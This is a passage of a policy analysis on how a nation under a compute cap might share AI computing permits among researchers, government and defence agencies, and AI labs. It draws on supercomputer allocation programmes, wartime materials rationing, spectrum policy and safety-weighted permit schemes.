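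Newcomers do worst in a queue that existing companies can join on the first day. A lottery gives them an equal chance per entry, but a small developer that needs a particular amount of compute may win nothing for years. Officials running a contest can choose to admit newcomers, as South Korea did when it admitted Motif late. But the ministry plans to give the remaining teams more of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a team that loses one round will find it harder to catch up before the next contest. Under a national cap, the team could make up the difference by buying new chips only if it also found someone willing to sell it permits.

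A government could limit these problems by using each method for a small part of the allowance. A queue works well enough for small requests if the agency caps each applicant's total and takes back unused permits after a few months. A lottery is a fair way to choose between applicants whom officials consider equally good, and it means officials do not have to invent reasons for scoring one a point or two above another. Selection by judgement is hardest to avoid for work that has no market price, such as university research, which governments usually ask other scientists to judge.

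## Reserving computing time for researchers through peer review

Scientists compete every year for free use of the US government's largest supercomputers, and other scientists judge their proposals. No treaty caps these machines, but each has a fixed number of hours in a year, so giving time to one project leaves less for the others, as it would under a national allowance.

The Department of Energy's two largest supercomputers open to outside users are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The department divides computing time on them three ways, as Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar explain in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (2026). Up to 60% goes to INCITE, an open competition for very large projects in any science. Another 30% goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and the directors of the two computing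 centres allocate the last 10%.

ALCC serves the department's own interests. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* asks for risky work close to the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and projects that bring in new users. No project may request more than 2 million of ALCC's 20 million node-hours on Frontier, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. (A node-hour is one hour's use of one of Frontier's 9,856 computers, or nodes.) The directors' awards are far smaller, typically 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, but researchers can apply for them at any time.

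### One proposal's path through INCITE

A team that wanted INCITE time in 2027 had to apply by 15 June 2026. It needed measurements showing that its software ran efficiently across many nodes, so the centres advised applicants to get a small trial award from a director at least two months before the deadline. The proposal had up to 15 pages of argument and a table linking each batch of node-hours to a scientific goal. The team also had to show that it could not do the work on a smaller machine.

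Panels of scientists, one for each discipline, then judge the proposals. INCITE (2026) gives them a questionnaire on how important the problem is and how original the research is compared with other work in the field. For companies' proposals, reviewers may also count the economic or strategic benefit to the business. Meanwhile, staff at the centres check whether the software is ready for the machine. The two assessments take about four months.

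A committee of managers from the centres makes the awards, subject to the department's approval. Potential impact counts most, according to INCITE's call for proposals, and the readiness check shows whether a highly ranked team could use the time. If good proposals ask for more hours than the machine has, the committee works out how much each team needs to achieve something significant. A rejected team can appeal against a procedural error but not the reviewers' opinion of its science.

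INCITE planned to announce its decisions in November 2026, and the winners can start on 1 February 2027. They must submit a report every quarter. Under the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's user policies, a project whose report is a month late cannot submit new jobs, and after three months everyone on the team loses access. Users also promise to try to publish their results.

Teams can lose time they don't use. A project that has used less than 10% of its award by 1 May may forfeit up to 30% of the remainder, and one still below 10% on 1 September may forfeit up to 75%. A team that had used only 5% of a 1.2 million node-hour award by 1 May could lose 342,000 node-hours. Argonne applies the same limits to INCITE projects but decides each case after talking to the project's leader, according to ALCF's *Pullback Policy*. This rule would be useful in a permit scheme, because unused permits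 waste the national allowance whether a university or a company holds them.

### The 2026 awards

For 2026, INCITE received 142 proposals and gave time to 75 projects. The table shows the requests and awards in millions of node-hours, which are not comparable across machines.

| Machine | Requested | Awarded | Requested ÷ awarded | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 | 37.0 | 2.2 | 50 |
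| Aurora | 53 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37 |
| Polaris | 6.9 | 2.45 | 2.8 | 15 |

One of the larger Frontier awards went to Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, to study a protein on the surface of HIV. It was for 1,228,800 node-hours, according to OLCF (2026). There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the award is equivalent to running about 140 nodes day and night. Each node has four AMD MI250X chips. AMD rates the chip at 383 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the H100 can do 1,979 trillion, which gives

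(1,228,800 ÷ 8,760) × 4 × (383 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 109 H100-equivalents

for a year. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 16,000 times as many. At peak speed, OpenAI's fleet could do the same number of operations in 33 minutes.

The comparison understates Frontier's speed on the simulations it was designed for, which need more precise 64-bit arithmetic. An MI250X is about 1.4 times as fast as an H100 at such arithmetic, so Amaro's award is closer to 800 H100s for this kind of work. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would therefore restrict traditional scientific computing only lightly. All of Frontier would need only about 7,600 permits. A research reserve would mainly have to provide for scientists who train and study AI models.

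### Programmes for smaller users and start-ups

INCITE suits teams that already know how to use a supercomputer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) offers an easier way in through ACCESS, which gives researchers time on a collection of university machines. When ACCESS opened in 2022, larger requests faced more scrutiny. A short description was enough for a small award, and only the largest requests went to a full panel, which met twice a year. Winners received credits they could exchange for time on different machines, whereas INCITE hours work on only one.

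NSF started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF. Government supercomputers supplied part of the computing, and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donated cloud credits and other resources. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that its total computing power equaled that of only about 5,000 H100 GPUs. That is around 0.03% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

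In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The centre will run a single portal, train users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply computing, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). It will still depend on those suppliers for chips. Under a national cap, companies would probably donate less computing, because a company that lent a university a machine would also give up the rent it could have earned on the machine's permit.

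The European Union's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free access. Companies can also apply if they promise to publish their results. Start-ups may find that condition, and the wait for peer review, hard to accept. In 2025 EuroHPC therefore opened quicker routes for them, including a "fast lane" for requests of up to 50,000 chip-hours, which it aims to answer within days. Fifty thousand chip-hours is equivalent to fewer than six chips running for a year, enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a competitive one.

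Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. In January 2025 the British government set a goal of expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How well reviewers choose

INCITE's reviewers judged 88% of the 2026 proposals, or about 125, worthy of computing time. There were only 75 awards, so about 50 good proposals were turned down. Reviewers can usually spot a poor proposal, but much of their work here was ranking good ones against each other, and research on peer review suggests that reviewers do this badly.

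In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that NSF had already decided on. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported in 2018 that 43 reviewers who scored 25 applications for American medical grants showed no measurable agreement. All 25 applications eventually won funding, so this was a very hard test of agreement, but INCITE's reviewers face a similar task when they choose among 125 meritorious proposals.

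Scores do contain some information. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 medical grants and found that those with worse scores led to fewer papers and citations, even after accounting for the applicant's record. None of these studies is about computing time. INCITE also has the readiness check, which is more objective than an opinion about importance because it depends on whether the software runs well on a thousand nodes.

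Peer review may also favour past winners. Thijs Bol and colleagues found in 2018 that Dutch scientists who narrowly won an early-career grant raised more than twice as much money over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost identical scores, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap. In the 2026 INCITE round, 19 of 20 renewals succeeded, compared with 46% of new proposals, partly because a renewal continues a project that reviewers have already approved for several years.

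INCITE commits 10% of its computing time to scientists who are within ten years of their PhD and have never led an INCITE project. In 2026 they received 16%. Reviewers rated 89% of their 37 proposals meritorious, but only 13, or 35%, won time. Established groups may have had better proposals among those rated meritorious, but they also have more staff to tune software and more experience of what the panels like.

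A partial lottery would limit both problems. Reviewers would reject weak proposals and accept the outstanding ones, and a draw would settle the rest. If INCITE had accepted its best 40 proposals in 2026 and drawn the other 35 winners from the remaining 85 good ones, each of those 85 would have had a 41% chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation has allowed draws between proposals of similar quality since 2021. If the ranking of the middle proposals is largely noise, a draw would save the time that reviewers waste producing it and applicants waste trying to influence it. But a draw cannot balance the awards across fields, and INCITE's committee would have to fit winning projects that need very different amounts of computing time into the hours left over.

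Delay is a more serious problem for AI research. The 2027 winners start seven and a half months after the deadline. At its 2025 growth rate, the world's stock of AI compute would double in that time, and a proposal to study the newest models could well be out of date before the first job ran. A research reserve would need a fast route for small projects, and perhaps a share of time that directors could give to urgent ones, in addition to an annual competition.

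### How big the reserve should be

A review panel can rank a protein simulation above a climate model, but it does not compare research projects with a company's chatbot. INCITE's reviewers divide a 60% share that the department set aside before they read any proposals. Before any scientific review of a national allowance, someone would also have to decide how much of it should go to research.

Suppose the invented country reserves 0.5 million of its 10 million permits for universities, which held 0.4 million H100-equivalents before the cap. Grandfathering would have given them 0.29 million permits. If the other holders divide the remaining 9.5 million in proportion to past use, Lab A receives about 95,000 fewer permits than it would without the reserve, a loss of roughly $280 million a year at an annual rent of $3,000 per permit. The whole reserve is worth $1.5 billion a year at that rent,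 and $9 billion at the $18,000 price in the auction example.

This is a hundred times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot and a little less than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Divided equally among 900 teams, it gives each about 556 H100-equivalents, five times Amaro's award by the same measure. With its chips running at half their peak speed, one team could do enough computing in a year to train DeepSeek-R1 about four times. The universities could instead pool their permits. Epoch AI writes that 1 million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Half that number would let academics repeat experiments that only companies can now run.

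Researchers would also need machines to use their permits. Owning and running enough machines for the full reserve would cost $5 billion a year, at $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent. By comparison, NSF's new operations centre costs $7 million a year. If a government reserved permits without paying for machines, universities would have permits they couldn't use and a strong reason to pass them to somebody who could.

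Requests are a poor guide to how much computing time to reserve. Researchers requested 2.2 times as much time on Frontier as INCITE could award, but this does not by itself justify doubling the supply. The time is free, and a team that expects the committee to trim its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Many teams also overestimate their needs. At NERSC, the department's computing centre in California, only 27% of projects on 1 April 2024 were on pace to use at least 90% of their award by the end of the year, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. By October, the share had risen to 40%.

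A government could learn more by offering some winning teams a choice between a permit and its market price in cash. If nearly all of them took the cash, that would probably mean that the reserve is too large or that the universities lack the staff and machines to use it. The test would not measure the research's value to everyone else, which is the main reason to subsidise it. Sastry and colleagues list steering compute towards beneficial AI as a possible use of compute policy, but they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable. The size of the reserve is a political choice, and it is probably best to start near what universities already use and raise the share as they show they can use more.

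### Selling and lending permits

Reserving computing for universities makes sense only if the country wants independent researchers to do large experiments even when they, or their administrators, would prefer the money. A university that needed money could earn $3,000 a year by renting out a permit, or much more in a tight market. Allowing this is reasonable if the aim is to let universities choose between money and computing, since a university could use the proceeds to hire a scientist and a company would get a permit it values more. But the reserve would then be a cash grant, which the government could make openly by auctioning the permits and giving universities the revenue.

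A ban on selling permits would not be enough, since companies could get round it as American refiners did with their oil import tickets. An AI company could fund a university institute, put its own engineers on the project and train a commercial model with the institute's permits, which the university would still formally hold.

Existing programmes look more at what users do with the time than at who they are. Companies can win INCITE awards. For 2026, Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, and the fusion company Type One Energy received 1.1 million on Frontier. Users who want to keep their results private have to pay the full cost. A permit reserve could copy that rule and also charge these users the market price of the permit. However, publication is an imperfect test because a company can publish a paper and keep the trained model, which may be the valuable part.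 For large training runs, the agency would have to decide in advance who gets the model.

Temporary lending is easier to defend. University permits could be idle over the summer. If universities returned spare permits to the agency, it could rent them to companies for a few weeks and put the income into a fund for research computing. ALCC already takes back unused time, though it gives that time to other research projects. Its first cut for the current year was on 1 November 2026, when projects that had used less than 10% of their award lost a quarter of the unused balance, according to DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. Individual universities should not make these deals themselves, because the summer rentals would gradually become permanent.

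### Access to finished models

Many scientists don't need to train a model. A biologist who wants help with code or a protein design needs access to a good one, and one copy of a model can serve many researchers. NAIRR's new centre is meant to offer AI models alongside computing. For this kind of work, credits for a frontier lab's service would probably achieve more than permits of equal value, because the lab has already paid for the training and runs its machines efficiently.

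If the cap covered inference, the credits would still use part of the allowance. The government would have to buy that capacity from the lab, or make research access a condition of the lab's permits.

Ordinary access is much less useful to people who study AI itself. They may need to see the numbers inside a model, change its training data, or retrain it without one ingredient to see what that ingredient does. A company can also withdraw a model before other scientists have checked a result, and it may forbid experiments that could embarrass it. Safety researchers employed by the labs can look inside the models, but they depend on the company they study. Some developers publish their models' internal numbers, which solves part of the problem because a university can keep a copy and run it on its own machines. The best of these models are still some months behind the most advanced ones.

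The two kinds of access therefore suit different researchers, and 0.5 million permits could be too many or too few depending on how many researchers need each kind. If most academics only want to use AI, a small reserve and a large budget for model credits would serve them well. But a country that wants outsiders to study how frontier models learn and check the companies' claims about them has to give some universities enough compute to train large models.

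## The share kept for government and defence

A government that rations compute also needs some for itself. Its civilian agencies forecast the weather and process tax returns, and its armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis and cyber defence. The invented country's government ran 0.6 million H100-equivalents before the cap. Grandfathering would leave it with 0.43 million, and few defence ministries would accept such a cut.

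### Four ways to secure compute

The simplest way to keep a share for government and defence is to reserve a block of permits before dividing the rest. If the government in the invented example keeps permits for all of its 0.6 million H100-equivalents, the other holders share 9.4 million. Lab A then receives about 77,000 fewer permits than under plain grandfathering, which costs it about $230 million a year at an annual rent of $3,000 per permit.

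Permits only give the state the right to run machines, so it may also want to own some. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons on about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Together, the chips have a fortieth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An agency with its own machines can keep secret data off other people's networks, and no supplier can cut it off. But the agency pays for the machines even when they are idle, and they soon become outdated.

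The state can instead buy services from companies that hold permits. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At the $13,000 a year assumed earlier for a chip and its permit, $200 million would rent about 15,000 H100-equivalents for a year. A presidential memo of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Buying services suits agencies whose needs vary, but suppliers can refuse work they object to.

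The state can also put its orders ahead of everyone else's by law. It then doesn't need to hold machines idle in reserve, but customers whose work is displaced have to wait.

### Priority ratings and allocation in American law

The US government can already give some orders priority over others under the Defense Production Act of 1950. An executive order divides the power to issue priority ratings among several departments by type of goods. The Commerce Department covers most industrial products, including computers, and lets the Defense Department and some other agencies rate their own orders. Orders rated DO go ahead of unrated orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. Only the Defense Secretary or the deputy secretary can decide which programmes get DX ratings.

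A supplier must normally accept a rated order for anything it usually sells, at no more than its usual price. It must delay other customers' orders if it can't otherwise deliver on time, and must put the same rating on its own orders for parts. The act protects the supplier from claims by customers whose orders it delays. A supplier that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, about the annual rent on three permits in the invented country, or imprisoned for up to a year.

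The act also contains an allocation power, which lets the government decide who gets a scarce material, service or facility. Under its rules, the Commerce Department can make a supplier reserve capacity for rated orders, or cap the quantity a user may have for a given purpose. Such a cap on compute would be very close to a permit. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. The President must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

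That act, still a bill, would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. Presidents declare emergencies easily, so the limit may be weak. But it would be odd to use emergency powers to run a compute cap meant to last for decades, and the Defense Production Act needs regular renewal. Congress moved that law's expiry date from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). By mid-September the date had moved to December, according to Phillips's *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026).

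The US government has used the Defense Production Act in AI mostly to impose reporting rules and make threats. The Biden administration used it to make developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), but that relied on a power to gather information and did not redirect any compute. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

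In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to override Anthropic's limits on military use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the label in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Trump said that month that the act and other existing laws already let him rein in AI threats. Phillips reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested such legal tools on frontier models.

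Critics think the act already reaches too far. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. Oil import quotas had the same problem. A compute reserve for "national security" would need a narrower definition to avoid it.

Under a cap, a rated order for chips would be of little use to an agency without permits to run them. The agency could instead place a rated order for computing services with a company that had permits, and the company would then have to turn away some of its own customers.

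### The Controlled Materials Plan

American officials found in the Second World War that priority ratings lose their value when too many orders get the top one. From 1940 they rated military orders A, B or C, with ten grades within each letter. Officials risked blame for delays if they gave a contract a lower rating, but lost nothing by giving it the top one. Contractors could also extend their ratings to any materials they thought they needed. So many orders carried an A-1 rating that in November 1941 officials split that grade into ten, and they later added AA and AAA above it.

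In the first half of 1942 the US government placed over $100 billion of war contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in any earlier year. By then a high priority rating was only a "hunting license" for materials, according to *Defensive War*, part of the official history of the wartime administration.

Factories filled orders with equal ratings by the date they received them, so the system turned back into a queue. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, explains that the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while an urgent Army order waited. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the country badly needed escort ships. Today's rules are better on this point because they rank equally rated orders first by required delivery date.

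The War Production Board, which ran the war economy, announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how it worked. Seven "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy and an office for civilian supplies, told the Board how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed quantity. The agencies divided their quantities among their main contractors, who divided theirs among subcontractors. Every order that reached a mill carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.

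Officials who allocate a fixed quantity have to choose between projects, while officials who assign priority ratings can avoid choosing. A Navy official could rate every contract A-1, but with a fixed allotment of steel, each tonne for one shipyard left a tonne less for the Navy's others. Suppose four agencies in the invented country each want 250,000 permits from the government's 600,000. If all four have top ratings, the agencies that apply last go short, however urgent their work. If each agency instead gets 150,000 permits, it can drop the projects it values least.

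The agencies still exaggerated their needs. For the last quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The Board allotted 16.9 million, about 10% more than the expected supply. This did little harm because agencies and contractors left part of their allotments unused. In the third quarter the agencies had passed on only 93% of their carbon steel. A government could not safely overbook compute permits like this, because it would break the treaty if permit holders used them all.

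Many historians have credited the plan with the surge in American arms production, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late. When the plan became compulsory, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak and the metals were no longer very scarce. The plan is therefore better evidence that allocating by quantity can keep claims under control than that it raises output. Officials revived the plan during the Korean War to end what Time called a "tangle of stopgap priorities".

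The plan rationed metals but not the valves and motors that factories also needed, so the Board had to schedule many of those separately. A compute scheme would have a similar gap, because a defence agency with enough permits could still have to wait for chips or a grid connection. A priority rating would help with those delays.

According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the armed services could distribute their metal to contractors as they saw fit. A compute agency could likewise give the defence ministry a fixed number of permits and let it choose the projects. The agency would then not need to know what the secret projects were.

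### Why free reserves are hoarded

An agency that hands back a free permit receives nothing for it and may not get it back if its needs grow. Suppose a defence ministry has 100,000 permits it does not expect to use this year. Companies would pay $300 million for them, but the ministry would receive none of that money, so even a small chance of needing the permits later is a good reason to keep them.

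The US armed forces use HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, in systems such as fire suppression on ships and in armoured vehicles. Congress requires the EPA to give mission-critical military uses the full quantity they need, within the national limit, so other users bear most of the cuts as the limit falls. If the invented country's allowance fell from 10 million to 5 million while the government kept permits for 0.6 million, the government's share would double from 6% to 12%.

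The HFC programme has some protection against hoarding, because permits expire at the end of each year and the EPA must review the priority uses at least every five years. The armed forces can still store the gas, though, which is impossible with computing time.

American agencies also use radio spectrum without paying its market price. The July 2025 law that restored the FCC's auctions required the government to look for frequencies to sell between 1.3 and 10.5 gigahertz. It excluded about 15% of that range: 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz, which the military uses for radar, and 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz, which carries military satellite links. Moving a warship's radar to another frequency can be very expensive, so there may be good reasons to protect these bands. But the protection also removes much of the pressure on the armed forces to show how much of this spectrum they need.

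Britain charges public bodies for radio spectrum so that they consider what it would be worth to another user. The fee reflects that value under a policy called administered incentive pricing, which followed a 1998 law. The Ministry of Defence pays the fee too, and it later gave up 190 megahertz, which the regulator Ofcom auctioned in 2018 for nearly £1.4 billion.

The case shows that a defence ministry can give up valuable spectrum, but it is weak evidence of the charge's effect. The British government had also set a target of releasing 500 megahertz of public spectrum by 2020, and the ministry might have given up the frequencies for that reason alone.

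Charging agencies for compute permits would work only if they could keep what they saved. The invented government could give its agencies an extra $1.8 billion a year and charge them $3,000 for each of their 600,000 permits. An agency that returned 100,000 permits would have $300 million to spend on something else. If the finance ministry then cut the agency's budget by the same amount, the agency would have no reason to return any.

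The armed forces could also lend permits they might need again. In the United States, companies can use frequencies between 3.55 and 3.7 gigahertz that the Navy needs for radar, but they have to clear a channel within minutes when sensors detect a ship's radar. Similar terms would suit compute that companies use for inference or for training runs they can pause.

### Counting secret compute

An international cap has to count military compute, or a government could exceed its allowance by calling a data centre military. This is difficult when the state owns the machines and will not let foreign inspectors see them. Secret work on rented machines causes little difficulty, because the supplier's permits already cover it.

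Chips can be counted without revealing what they are used for. The size of the El Capitan supercomputer is public, although much of its work is classified. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Inspectors could count racks of chips in a similar way and check their count against factory records.

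Small errors in the factory records would still matter. An error of 1% of the hypothetical country's allowance could leave 100,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, more than twice El Capitan's capacity. Measuring a site's power supply would help, but a military site could double its compute without drawing more power by switching to chips that are twice as efficient.

Whether a chip count is enough depends on the treaty. If it caps only the number of chips a country runs, other countries could accept some secrecy about how it uses them. If it limits training runs, almost any uninspected block could hide a breach. Running at half their peak speed, the 600,000 H100-equivalents in the invented government's block would take 28 minutes to pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Even 32 H100-equivalents would reach it in a year.

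Nuclear inspections have a similar exemption. The standard inspection agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. The country has to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it has withdrawn but need not reveal classified details. The agency can therefore keep count of the withdrawn material, but it cannot see directly whether someone is turning it into a weapon.

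Inspectors could instead check a few facts about how the chips are used. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest that on-chip mechanisms could record whether a training run passes a threshold without revealing the training data. They also ask who would do the checking and how the information would stay secure. A defence ministry would have particular reason to worry, since a monitoring device from abroad could also be used to spy.

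Governments might agree to exempt only a small block of compute from inspection. That could suit a state that needs secret computing for intelligence or weapons design, but not one that wants to train frontier models in secret. The United States would also have to accept that any exemption it won for its armed forces would apply to China's.

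## Making shares depend on safety practice

Auctions, free shares and queues all treat careful and careless AI labs alike. A government that accepted a cap because it feared dangerous AI might prefer to give careful labs more compute. It could refuse permits to labs that fail a safety standard, make careless labs hold more permits for each chip, regulate what labs do with their compute, or take free permits away from labs that ignore safety advice.

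### Safety as a condition of entry

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only developers who accept government oversight should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. These developers would have to announce frontier training runs in advance, describe their security, report on their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Over time, regulators could also require a risk assessment before each run and approve or refuse the run. Belfield expects the rules to affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

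Officials could attach the same conditions to a compute permit. They would make one yes-or-no decision about each lab, and the number of chips a permit covers would stay the same, so a lab that had already passed would gain nothing by becoming safer.

The government also has to be willing to exclude firms that fail the safety standard. Excluding Lab A in the invented country would shut down the 4.29 million H100-equivalents it keeps under grandfathering and cut off its customers. Belfield notes that in 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs. If a government had required this level then, it would have had to exclude every frontier lab or waive the rule as soon as it took effect.

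### Weighted permits

Christoph would instead vary the number of permits a developer needs. Independent evaluations would give each developer a multiplier, or weight, and one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computing. Christoph applies this only to training runs that a regulator considers high-stakes, but it could work for a whole national allowance:

machines a lab may run = permits ÷ weight

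Christoph doesn't suggest values for the weights, which set how many permits a lab needs per H100-equivalent. If an excellent lab had a weight of 0.8 and a poor one 1.25, and each held 3.4 million permits, the excellent lab could run 4.25 million H100-equivalents and the poor one 2.72 million. At an annual rent of $3,000 per H100-equivalent, the difference is worth about $4.6 billion a year.

Good ratings can push a country over its treaty limit. If every holder in the invented country earned a weight of 0.8, its 10 million permits would cover 12.5 million machines. The government would have to multiply every weight by the same correction:

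correction = machines covered by all permits ÷ national allowance

Here the correction is 1.25, which returns every weight to 1, so nobody gains from the good ratings. A lab benefits only if its rating is better than other holders'. The table starts from the grandfathered shares and gives the three labs different ratings. All quantities are in millions.

| Holder | Permits | Weight | Machines before correction | Machines after correction |
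|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4.29 | 0.8 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Lab B | 2.86 | 1.0 | 2.86 | 2.65 |
| Lab C | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| All others | 1.43 | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| **Total** | **10.00** | | **10.79** | **10.00** |

Lab B has an average rating but loses 0.21 million machines, worth about $620 million a year, because Lab A did well. This gives labs a reason to compete on safety, but also to keep good safety methods secret, since a rival that copied them would take some of their compute.

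*Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026) describes a similar correction in Europe's carbon market. When companies' claims to free permits exceed the supply, regulators scale all the claims down by one factor, which fell from 94% in 2013 to 78% in 2020. The current rules exempt the most efficient 10% of plants in each category from this reduction. If Lab A had this exemption, it would keep all 5.36 million machines and Lab B would drop to 2.44 million.

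Trading permits complicates the correction. If Lab C sells 100,000 permits to Lab A, those permits cover 125,000 machines instead of 80,000, so the country's total rises even though nobody has issued a new permit. The government would have to recalculate the correction after every sale. It could avoid this by requiring one permit per machine and applying the weight to an annual fee instead. With a basic fee of $3,000, an excellent lab would pay $2,400 per machine and a poor one $3,750, and sales would not change the total number of machines covered.

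Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to deter developers from cheating, but the penalties would have to be enormous. If a false rating is worth $2 billion a year and an audit has a one in ten chance of exposing it, cheating is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $18 billion, even if a lab that is caught must also return the $2 billion.

### How banks used their risk weights

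Christoph compares weighted permits with bank regulation. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and they need more of it for loans with a higher risk weight. Since the mid-2000s, international rules have let large banks estimate many of these risks with their own models.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). They found that banks systematically understated risk, especially when they had more to gain. Loans under the new rules had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew of the extra risk. In the United States, Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) compared the risk that different banks reported for the same shared loan and found that banks short of capital tended to report a lower risk.

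Christoph's evaluators would be independent, so AI labs could not write their own ratings, but much of the evidence would still come from the labs. Bank regulators addressed a similar problem in 2017 by agreeing that a bank's own models could reduce its total risk-weighted assets to no less than 72.5% of the standard calculation. A minimum weight for AI labs would similarly limit what a lab could gain by misleading its evaluators.

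### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating how companies use the compute they have. The proposal is for the United States alone, without an international cap. In its main example, frontier companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

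The publication rule is meant to spare regulators from deciding what counts as safety research, which is hard because a lot of work improves both safety and capability. A company that used its safety share to build better models would pay for all of the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, making the safety research less relevant. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing some exceptions for secret code, and raising the share once the system works.

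Serving customers could also become a cover for research. For example, a lab might sell computing power to a partner that used it to generate training data and sent the data back. The proposal would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Under the 70% and 25% minimums, Lab A's 4.29 million permits would cover 3 million machines for customers, 1.07 million for published safety research and 0.21 million for everything else. Those 0.21 million H100-equivalents could still do a training run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, in just over two days. This assumes they run at half their peak 16-bit speed, which is itself half an H100's 8-bit speed. A percentage rule slows research but does not limit the size of a model, and the permitted amount of research grows with the national allowance.

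### A model of who should give up compute

More compute for safety means less for customers or for capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models which of the two should be cut. Its figures are for a hypothetical lab and depend on assumed risks.

The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without extra safety work, the chance of losing control of AI in that period is 75%, a number Gan takes from an AI Futures Project example. Compute doubles every six months, and capability advances at a pace proportional to

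research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Progress scales with the square root of the research share, so halving the share slows progress at a given moment by only 29%, and the lab finishes 4.1 months late. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, with diminishing returns. The regulator tries to minimise the risk without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or delaying any capability by more than a year.

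If customers give up the compute, capability research stays on schedule. If capability researchers give it up, safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but customers have to wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when the research is finished. Gan finds that taking the compute from customers does less harm if they would get more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the research is finished. Below that share, capability research should contribute too.

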